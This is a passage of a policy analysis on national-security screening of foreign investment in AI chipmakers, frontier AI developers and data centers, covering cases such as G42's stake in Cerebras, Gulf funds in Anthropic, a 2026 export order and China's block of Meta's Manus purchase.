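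The direct cost was probably modest. Cerebras had hoped to raise an estimated $800 million, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). If having money sooner was worth 10% a year to the company, a six-month delay to the $800 million and to G42's $335 million would have cost about $57 million. Employees who hoped to sell their shares also had to wait.

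Private investors eventually filled the gap. They put $1.1 billion into Cerebras at a valuation of $8.1 billion days before it withdrew its first IPO filing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). The company said only that it did not intend to go ahead "at this time", and it was unclear whether the funding was the reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025).

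Existing shareholders may even have gained from the wait. In 2024 the expected valuation was $7 billion to $8 billion, so Cerebras would have had to sell at least 10% of the company to raise $800 million. In May 2026 it sold 30 million shares, about 14% of the company, at $185 each, the listing price given in its *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale raised $5.55 billion before fees and valued the company at roughly $41 billion. The shares rose about 70% on the first day.

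This was luck, and CFIUS deserves no credit for it. Demand for fast AI chips had soared, and in January 2026 OpenAI had signed a deal with Cerebras worth more than $20 billion, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The same delay could have ruined a startup without a customer willing to pay $300 million in advance.

#### Was the clearance a miss?

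Senate Banking Democrats think the deal should have worried officials more. Their paper *American National Security For Sale* lists the clearance as the first of ten Trump administration actions that benefited the Emirates. Four days before Trump took office, a company linked to G42's chairman had agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for half a billion dollars. The Democrats see a possible "pay to play" scheme.

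The Democrats also cite reports that G42 provided American technology that China used to improve its missiles, and that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm to obscure its ties. The first report, if true, counts seriously against G42, whatever form its shares took. They add that Cerebras has since expanded in the Emirates and plans to build a supercomputer in Abu Dhabi.

The purchase already seemed headed for approval before the cryptocurrency deal, which weakens the corruption charge in this case. The Democrats also cite no technology that leaked through the shares. That is weak evidence of safety, since a leak might well be secret. But the expansion in Abu Dhabi isn't evidence of a leak either, because a company can open an office near its largest customer whether or not that customer owns shares.

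Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, defended the administration at a congressional hearing in February 2026. He said officials had done "very thorough due diligence" and that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its earlier Chinese ties, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026). He denied improper conduct, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway.

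Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reported that Helberg also praised G42's plan to let American officials check who uses its chips. G42 announced that plan almost eleven months after the clearance, so it is weak evidence of whether CFIUS was right in March 2025. Feldman thanked Trump for making America the best place to invest in AI and the Emirati leadership for supporting American companies.

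Helberg credited Emirati investment with reviving Cerebras. The figures support him if "investment" includes G42's orders, which came before the clearance and did not depend on it. They are weaker evidence that the $335 million share purchase saved the company.

It is unclear whether G42 completed the purchase as planned. Cerebras had only 3.7 million non-voting shares outstanding when it listed, far fewer than the 22.9 million that G42 had agreed to buy. Each non-voting share can convert into a voting share. The votes would matter little here, because holders of another share class have about 99% of them, but officials who are reassured by non-voting shares should check whether they can convert.

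On the public evidence, the clearance looks defensible. The shares gave G42 little it did not already have as a customer, and blocking the purchase would not have ended that relationship. G42 was still the largest customer in October 2025, according to Semafor. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, June 2026) reported that G42 had agreed to deploy a Cerebras supercomputer in India. G42's leverage over Cerebras has probably shrunk since 2024, because Cerebras now has $26.1 billion in future revenue commitments (International Business Times, *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal*, 2026).

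### Five other deals

Other chip cases involved larger stakes, and in most of them the buyer wanted the whole business.

| Target and buyer | What governments did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lattice**, US: Canyon Bridge bid $1.3 billion in 2016 | Trump blocked the deal in 2017 | By the end of 2021, Lattice's shares were worth more than eight times the offer |
| **Magnachip**, South Korea: Wise Road, a Chinese fund, bid $1.4 billion in 2021 | CFIUS found a security risk, and the parties gave up | By 2025 the shares were worth less than a fifth of the offer |
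| **Newport Wafer Fab**, UK: Nexperia took full ownership in 2021 | Ministers ordered it to sell 86% in 2022 | The American company Vishay bought the plant for $177 million |
| **EMCORE's chip business**, US: HieFo paid about $3 million in 2024 | Trump ordered a sale in January 2026 | HieFo had owned the business for 20 months by then |
| **Nexperia**, Netherlands: Chinese investors paid $2.75 billion in 2017 | The Dutch government allowed the sale, then intervened in 2025 | China stopped exports of Nexperia chips, and carmakers ran short |

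#### Lattice and Magnachip

Lattice makes programmable chips, which customers can configure after buying them. Few companies make such chips, and the US government used Lattice's products. Officials also knew that the buyer, Canyon Bridge, got its money from the Chinese state. These facts made a strong case for stopping the purchase, even though Lattice was smaller than its main rivals and said it did not sell to the military.

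Lattice's later success shows that the company did not need Canyon Bridge, but not that the sale would have done harm. Canyon Bridge's 2017 purchase of the British chip designer Imagination is better evidence of the risk. Imagination first sold its American processor unit separately, which helped the deal avoid CFIUS review. In 2020 the Chinese state company behind Canyon Bridge tried to put its own people on Imagination's board, and backed down after British politicians objected. The attempt suggests that a fund that looks like a passive investor may not stay passive, though it doesn't prove theft.

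The case against the Magnachip purchase was much weaker. Magnachip was a Delaware company listed in New York, but it did nearly all its research and manufacturing in South Korea. It made power chips and the chips that drive OLED screens. The buyer and Magnachip had not filed with CFIUS, which asked for a notice and then temporarily barred them from closing the deal. South Korea could also review the sale itself because it had classified the screen technology as nationally important.

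CFIUS never explained publicly what danger the sale posed to the United States. It may have worried about a shortage of screen chips or about a Chinese company gaining an ally's technology. But Korean officials were better placed to judge the technology risk and could have stopped the deal themselves. Unless classified evidence showed a more serious risk, this looks like the most likely false positive of the five.

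The fall in Magnachip's share price overstates the cost of that decision. The company lost business to competitors and closed its screen-chip operation in 2025, which might have happened under Wise Road too. Still, shareholders who could have sold for $29 a share in 2021 bore most of the loss, and many of them were probably American.

#### Newport and EMCORE

Newport Wafer Fab mostly made older kinds of silicon chips, including power chips for cars. Britain's national security adviser reviewed its purchase by Chinese-owned Nexperia and reportedly found no good reason to stop it. Ministers later reviewed the deal again under a new screening law. They worried less about the plant's existing products than about the possibility that it would resume work on compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements. That work might have given Nexperia access to expertise in South Wales.

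That potential was real, as Vishay has since announced plans to make chips at Newport from silicon carbide, a compound semiconductor. But Nexperia said it had offered to stay out of compound chips and to let the government help manage the site. If officials could have enforced those terms, a forced sale was stricter than necessary. The plant survived and found a buyer, so the main harms were more than two years of uncertainty for its workers and a warning to other foreign buyers.

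EMCORE's business was tiny by comparison, but its chips use indium phosphide, a material well suited to lasers that send data through optical fiber. Fewer companies can make these chips than silicon ones. According to the Treasury, HieFo could gain sensitive know-how and divert supply away from the United States. A filing threshold based on deal size would almost certainly have missed this deal.

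HieFo's purchase of EMCORE's chip business was a miss by the committee's own standard, as was Suirui's purchase of Jupiter Systems. It is much less clear whether the HieFo deal did harm. HieFo's founders had worked at EMCORE, so they already knew much about the technology, and EMCORE had turned to navigation equipment and wanted to leave the chip business. A quick block might have kept the chips under American ownership, or the plant might have closed. By 2026, a forced sale could protect only future supply.

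#### Nexperia

Nexperia makes billions of simple parts such as diodes and transistors. When the Dutch chipmaker NXP sold it in 2017, the sale seemed little cause for alarm because several other companies made similar parts. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, later took control.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. He cited serious failings in its management and feared that it would move know-how and production out of Europe. Days later, a Dutch court suspended its chief executive, the founder of Wingtech. China responded by banning exports of the chips that Nexperia finished there, which made up about 70% of its output. Honda halted work at a Mexican plant, and other carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China began to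 let some shipments through.

The shortage came from China's response to the Dutch order, and it hurt so much because Nexperia finished most of its chips in China, where it had inherited a large factory from NXP. Blocking the 2017 sale would not by itself have moved that work elsewhere, though a different owner might have done so. This weakens the case for calling the sale a miss.

Nexperia also shows a weakness in Moran's test of whether buyers could easily switch suppliers. Substitutes existed, but a carmaker can need months to test and approve a new part, so a country with plenty of alternative suppliers over two years can have almost none over two weeks. For cheap parts like these, larger stocks and a second approved supplier would probably give more protection per dollar than a ban on foreign owners.

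### What made the stronger cases strong

No single fact settled these cases. Cerebras had more unusual technology than Lattice, but its investor wanted only a small, non-voting stake. Nexperia's products were ordinary, but its customers could not switch suppliers quickly. EMCORE's business cost only a few million dollars but mattered more to American supply than Magnachip's.

An investor's record was most useful when it gave specific evidence of how the investor might behave. Canyon Bridge's early plan to avoid a review gave officials a reason to doubt its promises. G42's past with Huawei was also a warning, but banning the share purchase would not have addressed most of the risk. Wise Road's nationality alone was much weaker evidence of whether its proposed purchase of a Korean display-chip maker could harm the United States.

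When an investor is also a customer, officials should ask how much danger the shares add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer like G42 has a 10% chance of passing technology to a rival state even without shares, and that this would do 50 times as much harm as the investment is worth. Blocking the investment then makes sense only if the shares raise that chance by more than about 2 percentage points. If non-voting shares raised it to 10.5%, the expected added harm would be only a quarter of the investment's value, and a block would do more harm than good. An official who compared the original 10% with the 2% threshold would block the purchase anyway. If a board seat raised the chance to 14%, the expected added harm would be twice the investment's value, and a block would make sense.

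The same reasoning can make a small stake more worrying. If a company depends on one customer for 87% of its revenue, that customer may be able to get technical help, delay a product or influence hiring without casting a vote. CFIUS can use the customer relationship as evidence of influence when it reviews the stake, but it generally can't stop ordinary sales. Export licensing is better suited to stopping sales of products that need a license.

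### Designers, manufacturers and toolmakers

People who favor broad review, narrow review or direct protection of technology would treat the three parts of the chip industry differently.

| | Broad review | Narrow review | Direct protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI chip designers** | Make investors file any stake that brings a board seat or access to designs | Review investors with suspicious backing and leave passive stakes alone | Secure the design files and license sensitive exports |
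| **Chip manufacturers** | Review foreign purchases of plants, including those that make older chips | Step in when customers could not replace the supply in time | Hold stocks and approve second suppliers |
| **Toolmakers** | Cover makers of machines, key parts and materials | Focus on tools that only a few companies can make | License exports of machines, software and repair services |

Most of an AI chip designer's value is in its files and people, and an owner can move both. Broad review of these companies is therefore easiest to justify when an investor wants a board seat or technical access. It is hard to justify for a small passive stake, especially in a startup that needs cash quickly. If the Singapore fund accepted financial reports but no design files, CFIUS could reasonably clear its stake unless it had evidence against the fund itself. If a fund were also the startup's main customer,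 officials would need to read the sales contracts as well as the shareholder agreement.

A manufacturer's plant is harder to move than a designer's files, so supply deserves more weight when a deal involves a manufacturer. Foreign state ownership need not be a reason to reject a deal. Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala owns most of GlobalFoundries, a large American chip manufacturer. The US government has agreed to give the company $300 million for AI data center technology, according to The Circuit's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries secures $300M U.S. funding for AI chip technology* (2026). The Commerce Department will take a stake of about 1% under a separate agreement. The government evidently regards the company as more useful than dangerous, though the funding doesn't prove that its owner poses no risk.

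Promises to keep supplying customers make sense for manufacturers and sometimes for equipment companies. RUSI notes that in 2025 British ministers required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience, which makes specialist scientific equipment, to keep making and supplying its products from the UK. A similar condition could prevent a new owner from closing a chip plant to help its factories at home. It would offer less protection against an export ban by the owner's government, so officials should also check where the company packages and tests its chips.

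Toolmakers probably justify the strictest review of the three, because many manufacturers may depend on one or two suppliers. In 2016 President Obama blocked a Chinese fund from buying the American business of Aixtron, a German company whose machines grow the thin layers used in compound chips. Aixtron had been struggling, partly because a Chinese customer had cancelled most of a large order a few months before the bid. The cancellation made Aixtron cheaper and more eager to sell, though it doesn't prove that the customer and the buyer were working together. The company recovered without the sale, and by the end of 2021 its shares were worth well over twice the Chinese offer.

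Strict review of toolmakers doesn't have to cover every company that sells to a chip plant. A maker of office furniture or standard pumps has many competitors, but a company that makes the only suitable lens or valve may matter more than a famous chip brand. Officials could ask chip manufacturers which suppliers they could not replace within a year and require filings for foreign stakes in those suppliers. The list would need regular updates. It would also need some confidentiality, since a hostile buyer could use it to pick targets.

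## Foreign stakes in frontier AI developers

G42, the Emirati company that bought into Cerebras, is also linked to three frontier AI developers through an investment company called MGX. G42 launched MGX in 2024 with Mubadala, the state fund that owns most of GlobalFoundries. MGX now owns parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs both G42 and MGX.

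An owner who learned how a frontier developer trains its models could use that knowledge anywhere. The developers also need far more money than Cerebras did, so turning away a harmless investor could do more damage.

### Who has invested, and how much

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund backs Humain, which has invested in xAI. Singapore's GIC has also invested in Anthropic. None of these countries is on Trump's 2025 list of adversaries.

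Public reports name these investors but seldom give the size of their stakes or their rights. The size of a funding round, however, puts a rough upper limit on the stake an investor could have bought in it. MGX co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It then joined a $65 billion round that valued the company at $965 billion. The full $65 billion would have bought only about 7% of Anthropic.

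Semafor reports that Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but later changed its mind. The most likely reason is the cost of computing power, on which the company was spending at least $1.25 billion a month. When the benefit of an investment grows, the action threshold rises, so it can be reasonable to accept a risk one used to refuse. But Anthropic would bear only part of the harm if a foreign state learned its secrets, so its change of mind is weak evidence that the country should accept the risk too.

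### What a stake gives its holder

Whether CFIUS can review a minority stake depends mainly on the rights that come with it. The table shows how the definitions in Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations apply to the rights an investor might negotiate, assuming for now that the developer is a sensitive business.

| Right | What the investor gains | Can CFIUS review the stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary votes | A small say in shareholder decisions | Not for this reason alone |
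| Board seat | Plans, budgets and a vote on strategy | Yes |
| Observer at board meetings | Much of the same information, without a vote | Yes |
| Financial reports | Revenue, spending and cash | Not for this reason alone |
| Technical information | Possibly the methods for training models | Only if it concerns critical technology or certain infrastructure |
| Veto over selling the whole company | Protection for the investor's money | Not for this reason alone |
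| Veto over dismissing senior executives | Power over management | Yes, because this can amount to control |
| Non-voting shares | A share of any gains | Depends on what other rights come with them |

The size of a stake does not by itself determine control. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company with 7% of the votes has control because it can also terminate the target's significant contracts. In another, a foreign company with 20% has no control because it has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive. A 20% stake in Anthropic would be worth $193 billion at the $965 billion valuation, and it could fall outside the committee's authority if the holder had no board rights, technical access or role in decisions.

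A state can also invest as a limited partner, putting money into a fund that someone else runs. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign limited partner sits on a fund's advisory board, but its indirect stake in the target is not a covered investment because the partner has no control over the fund, no access to the target's technical information and no role in the target's decisions. This exemption is sensible for a harmless pension fund. A hostile state could use the same structure, but it would learn little unless someone at the fund broke the rules.

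CFIUS is right to treat board observers and directors alike. A frontier developer's board papers might include test results for unreleased models or the schedule for the next training run, and an observer can pass these on as easily as a director can.

MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so even ordinary financial reports could let it compare how fast the three rivals are spending on computing power. When several investors linked to the same state own shares in one company, officials consider them together to judge who controls it. That rule would help if MGX and Mubadala both held shares in Anthropic, but it does not cover one investor's small stakes in competing companies.

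#### Leverage without rights

An investor with no special rights may still have influence if the company expects to need more money from it. Founders who want a Gulf fund to invest in their next round might hesitate to criticize its government, or might be more willing to sell that government their best models.

CFIUS has trouble reviewing this kind of influence before it produces a formal right. The definition of control includes "other means" of deciding important matters, so extreme dependence on an investor might qualify, but ordinary eagerness to please one would not. If the investor later used its position to obtain a board seat, CFIUS could review that change in rights.

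Anthropic does not look very dependent on any single investor now. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Losing a planned $5 billion investment would deprive it of less than 4% of that amount. But Mowshowitz estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Anthropic will have to get the rest from customers, lenders or investors. If its sales disappointed, a large investor would have more leverage when threatening to stay out of the next funding round.

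### The gap in the law

The large chatbot companies probably count as sensitive businesses because of the personal data they hold. A company can qualify by holding certain categories of identifiable data, including data on health and financial distress, on more than a million people. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, so a popular service could easily hold enough of this data. Chatbot conversations don't fall under the separate category for private messages, which covers communication between people.

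xAI may qualify for a reason unrelated to AI. Its parent company is SpaceX, which makes rockets, and rockets are on the US Munitions List. A foreign investor that took a SpaceX board seat would probably have to file even if no export control covered xAI's models.

A chatbot company's personal data is enough to let CFIUS review a foreign investor's board seat, but access to the company's technical information is covered more narrowly. Under the regulation, that access makes an investment reviewable only if the information reveals non-public details of certain critical infrastructure or is necessary to make a critical technology. If no export control covers a developer's models, the methods for training them don't qualify. A foreign fund could then negotiate access to those methods without a board seat, and CFIUS might have no authority over the investment.

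The same gap applies to an investor's rights over company decisions. A stake that gives the investor a say over how the company uses customer data would be a covered investment, but one that gives a say over safety tests might not be. CFIUS could still review that stake if the investor's power was broad enough to amount to control.

The filing rule for state-backed investors is almost certain to miss their stakes in the largest AI developers. An investor must file if it acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the investor. At Anthropic's valuation, a quarter of the company would cost about $241 billion, while MGX aims to manage just over $100 billion in total. The rule is likely to burden state funds that invest in small companies, because it would also apply to a $25 million stake in a startup worth $100 million.

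### Did the 2026 export order close the gap?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreigners access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it took the models offline for everyone.

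The order probably made Anthropic a critical technology business, but only while the order was in effect. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* includes emerging and foundational technologies "controlled under section 1758" of a 2018 export law. Commerce based the order partly on a clause of section 1758 that allows interim controls, so on a literal reading the two models became critical technology immediately. This reading also fits the purpose of section 1758. In the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, Congress told officials to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not covered by the other categories of critical technology.

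One reason for doubt is that Section 1758 calls for several agencies to identify these technologies together, but Commerce seems to have acted largely on its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told lawmakers that the process for such letters differs from the one for licenses. He also said that another part of the department assesses models, according to S&P Global.

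Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the bureau has described technologies "identified pursuant to Section 1758" as critical technologies. If identification by several agencies is required, an emergency letter may not be enough. But the test in the CFIUS regulation is whether the government controls a technology under the section, and Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction* describes it the same way. That wording makes the literal reading more persuasive.

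Commerce also cited a rule against exports for military-intelligence uses, but that rule alone would not have been sufficient. It restricts what people may do with an item without adding the item to the control list. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, treats listing the models as an option Commerce did not take.

A court might also have found the order unlawful. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. But these objections are weaker for screening, because a foreign investor might obtain the weights or training methods themselves. Harvard Law Review notes that access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. An order covering only weights could have triggered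 mandatory filing without affecting ordinary users.

#### Eighteen days

Even on the literal reading, the order had little effect on investors, because passive ones still had no duty to file.

Whether parties must file with CFIUS generally depends on what counted as critical technology when they signed a binding agreement (eCFR). MGX had joined Anthropic's $65 billion round by June 1, so the order probably came too late to require a filing for that deal. CFIUS might have been able to review a deal signed before June 12 and closed a few days after that date, but the parties would not have had to report it.

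Commerce withdrew the order on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He had also said that officials were working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports. A French fund that signed for an observer's seat on June 15 would therefore probably have had to file, while the same fund signing on July 15 would not, even though it would have been no safer.

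Export controls had created another route to mandatory filing. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to the control list. It planned to require licenses worldwide from that May, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule but did not formally remove the entry until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

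The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the worldwide license requirement as a "Regional Stability" control. Listed technology under that kind of control counts as critical technology. A cautious lawyer could therefore have argued that the leading developers formally had critical technology when MGX co-led Anthropic's February round. Because CFIUS keeps filings confidential, outsiders can't tell whether anyone filed for that reason.

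The November rule ended that argument and reopened the gap. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) advise parties to analyze critical technology early in a deal, but whether a frontier developer's technology counts as critical has depended on a letter that lasted 18 days and a rule that nobody enforced. This uncertainty burdens harmless investors and does little to stop a determined hostile one.

Kilcrease's proposed investment-only entry on the control list would be a better tool. It could cover the weights and training methods of the most capable models without taking any model away from users, and a French fund would have less to worry about. A Gulf fund would probably be outside it too, unless officials chose the covered countries by their ties to China rather than by the US arms embargo list. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish technical criteria in a temporary category of the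 control list, so that investors could at least read them before signing.

### What a stock market listing changes

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before listing its shares. Once a developer is listed, a foreign fund can buy its shares on the stock market, and the company can't vet the buyer. CFIUS generally can't review these purchases if the fund remains passive.

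A listing can also make foreign ownership safer. Investors often lose special rights from private funding rounds when a company lists. The company can sell new shares to the public, so it depends less on one rich fund. US securities law also requires investors to report when they acquire more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. But at Anthropic's June valuation, 5% would be about $48 billion, so some very large holders might not have to report under that rule.

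Foreign shareholders, such as a fund that bought 5% of the ordinary shares, would find it hard to change Anthropic's strategy through votes. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that would take charge if enough founders left. But founders with that much power could give a favored investor information or influence, and other shareholders might be unable to stop them.

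Officials should therefore pay less attention to votes at a company like Anthropic and more to private agreements. A listing prospectus usually describes a company's material contracts, which might reveal an investor's special rights or its role as a supplier. CFIUS is watching AI closely as the industry attracts foreign investors, according to MLex (2026). Reading prospectuses would be an easy way to find deals that nobody filed with the committee.

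### China's order against Meta

Foreign governments can also block American buyers. Manus, which makes AI agents that carry out tasks for users, moved from China to Singapore in June 2025. Meta acquired it that December, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. On April 27, 2026, China's state planning agency prohibited the $2 billion purchase and ordered the companies to unwind it.

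The prohibition was probably the first in the AI sector to become public under China's 2021 screening rules (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). The agency announced it in one sentence that cited "laws and regulations" (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Outsiders therefore have even less evidence about whether the deal was dangerous than they had in the Magnachip case.

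China may have worried that Meta would gain technology or skilled engineers. MLex's *China's block of Meta-Manus deal underscores higher bar for cross-border tech deals* (2026) presents the decision as a sign that China now ties AI and technical talent to national security. If talent was the main concern, the order was poorly suited to it, because Meta had owned Manus for about four months and may already have learned how Manus built its product. Engineers can also take jobs elsewhere, whoever owns the company.

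The order could deter other Chinese founders from moving abroad to sell to an American buyer, which may have been part of its purpose. It could also lead them to leave before they build anything worth protecting, or discourage investors from backing them. Bloomberg Tax's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that it would chill China's AI sector. American critics attribute the same harms to CFIUS, but here they would fall mostly on China.

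Manus moved to Singapore, but its Chinese ties still expose it to restrictions from both the US and China. The US Treasury's proposed outbound rules could bar Americans from investing in a company like Manus, and China has barred an American company from buying it. A founder who moves abroad for honest commercial reasons could therefore lose both American investors and an American buyer.

### Three stakes and the action threshold

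Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would lose $100 billion if a hostile state learned a frontier developer's most important secrets. Three foreign investors want to buy shares. The table shows how much each purchase would add to the chance of that harm, and the average loss if officials cleared the purchase, imposed conditions or blocked it. Conditions cost $20 million for each purchase.

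| Investor | Added chance of harm | Action threshold | Clear | Conditions | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive fund buying 2% | 0.01% | 0.2% | **$10 million** | At least $20 million | $200 million |
| State investor with rights to technical information | 0.5% | 0.1% | $500 million | **$70 million** | $100 million |
| Lead investor with a board seat that also supplies computing power | 1% | 0.5% | $1 billion | **$220 million** | $495 million |

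#### The passive fund

At Anthropic's valuation, a 2% stake would be worth about $19 billion, but a passive holder gets little that would help it steal anything. In the example, the purchase would have to be 20 times as dangerous to justify blocking it.

Supporters of narrow review would leave this fund alone. Supporters of broad review might want it to report who provides its money, in case it is a front, but would have little reason to block its investment once they knew. Supporters of direct protection would rather spend the effort on keeping hackers out. The most useful disclosure would be any side agreement with the developer. If the developer had privately promised the fund technical briefings, the fund would not be passive, regardless of how its shares were labeled.

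#### The state investor

A small stake with information rights can be more dangerous than a much larger one without them. In the example, limiting the investor to financial results removes 90% of the added risk. Imposing this condition is far better than clearing the original terms and somewhat better than losing the investment. If the secrets were worth only $10 billion, imposing it would still be best, at a cost of $25 million, but clearing the original terms, at $50 million, would be better than blocking the deal.

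Broad review would require this investor to file before closing. Narrow review would require a filing only if officials had evidence against the state or knew that the investor wanted technical access. A developer that practiced direct protection could keep its training methods from all investors, so the dispute would matter much less. Officials would need to see the exact wording of the information rights and know whether the fund's staff could share what they learned with their government. Current law is weakest on this point because CFIUS may never receive the contract if no export control covers the models.

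#### The investor that supplies computing power

A supplier may have more influence than a shareholder. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A supplier could slow the next model by delaying some of that capacity, even if it held no shares. If it also ran the servers, it might be able to reach the model weights, depending on how the data center is secured.

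In the example, the investor already has a 3% chance of causing the harm as a supplier, and the shares and board seat raise that to 4%. As with G42 and Cerebras, only the extra percentage point counts against the investment if the supply contract would continue without it. Limiting the investor to a purely financial stake, with no board seat, removes 80% of the added risk, so approval with conditions is again the best choice.

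The answer changes if a rejected investor would also withdraw its computing power. Suppose the developer would then fall behind, causing the country to lose $5 billion. Blocking the deal would remove the 4% risk but lead to an average loss of about $4.8 billion, compared with $4 billion if officials cleared it. Attaching conditions would still be best, with an average loss of about $3.2 billion, but most of that remaining loss would come from the supply contract.

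Supporters of broad review would probably insist on examining this deal, and many supporters of narrow review would agree. Security at the data center would matter more than either kind of review, because it could reduce the 3% risk that remains after officials have dealt with the shares. Before deciding, officials would need to know whether the investor could cut off the computing power, how quickly the developer could replace it, and whether the supply contract depended on the investment.

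## Foreign money in data centers

Foreign investors are buying into data centers as well as the AI developers that use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in a 2025 guide to an export rule that has since lapsed that different parties may own the building, own the chips, guard the site, secure the software and use the computing power. The harm a foreign party can do depends on which of these roles it has, and no single law covers them all.

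| Foreign party's role | Possible harm | US law that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner of the building** | Shuts tenants out or lets spies in | CFIUS, if the buyer gains control of a US business or certain rights in a sensitive one |
| **Lender** | Makes demands when the owner is short of cash, or takes over after a default | Usually none, unless the loan brings control or rights like an owner's |
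| **Operator** | Reaches the servers or copies data | CFIUS, if it buys into a US business; the Justice Department's data rule for some contracts |
| **Equipment supplier** | Disables cooling or power through a software update | Commerce Department powers over technology supply chains |
| **Power supplier** | Cuts off electricity | CFIUS and the federal energy regulator, if it buys a US power company |
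| **Neighbor to a military site** | Watches or listens to the base | CFIUS's real estate rules |
| **Tenant who rents the chips** | Trains models for a rival state | Export controls if the center is abroad; much less if it is in the United States |

The data rule is useful because it applies even when nobody buys shares. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), in force since April 2025, prohibits or restricts deals that would give certain countries, or people tied to them, access to such data. It can cover a Chinese maintenance contractor who owns no part of the data center.

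Equipment is less well covered. The Commerce Department can act against risky foreign suppliers. Officials had signaled interest in a rule specifically for data centers but had not finalized one by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

*Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, warns that adversaries can attack a data center through its cooling system or building-management software as well as its servers. It gives the example of attackers who took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperature, forcing stores to throw out stock. It also cites warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are already positioning themselves inside infrastructure networks so they can disrupt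 them in a crisis.

WilmerHale sells advice on these risks, but its technical point is sound. It supports checking equipment more than screening investors, since a hacker can defrost a supermarket's freezers without owning the supermarket. The firm tells developers to trace who designs, updates and services each control system and who ultimately owns the vendor. An American owner who skips those checks could be more exposed than a Kuwaiti owner who makes them.

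### When CFIUS can review a US data center

CFIUS can review foreign control of any existing US business, including a data center company. For minority stakes, ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* (2026) describes three ways a data center company can count as a sensitive business: its center is at a submarine cable landing point, it produces or develops critical technology, or it maintains or collects sensitive personal data.

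These tests can miss data centers that matter a great deal for AI. Suppose the Singapore fund took a 15% stake and a board seat in a company that rents out halls of Nvidia servers in Ohio. The company uses export-controlled chips but doesn't make them, and it has no cable landing. If its tenants encrypt everything, it could also argue that it holds no personal data it can read. CFIUS might then have no authority over the stake, although it could review the same fund's stake in a startup that designs export-controlled networking chips.

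A new project can escape the control test too. That test applies to US businesses, and a foreign company that buys an empty field and builds on it hasn't acquired one. CFIUS then has only its power over real estate, which covers purchases and leases near listed military sites and in certain ports. That was enough in May 2024, when President Biden ordered MineOne, a Chinese-controlled cryptocurrency miner, to sell land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. But if MineOne had built in a remote part of Nevada, CFIUS might have had no jurisdiction.

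But few large projects start from scratch. A developer often buys a project company that already has permits, a grid connection or a customer, and CFIUS may treat that company as a US business, as it did with the wind farm companies that Ralls bought. CFIUS can also review a joint venture if the American partner contributes an existing business.

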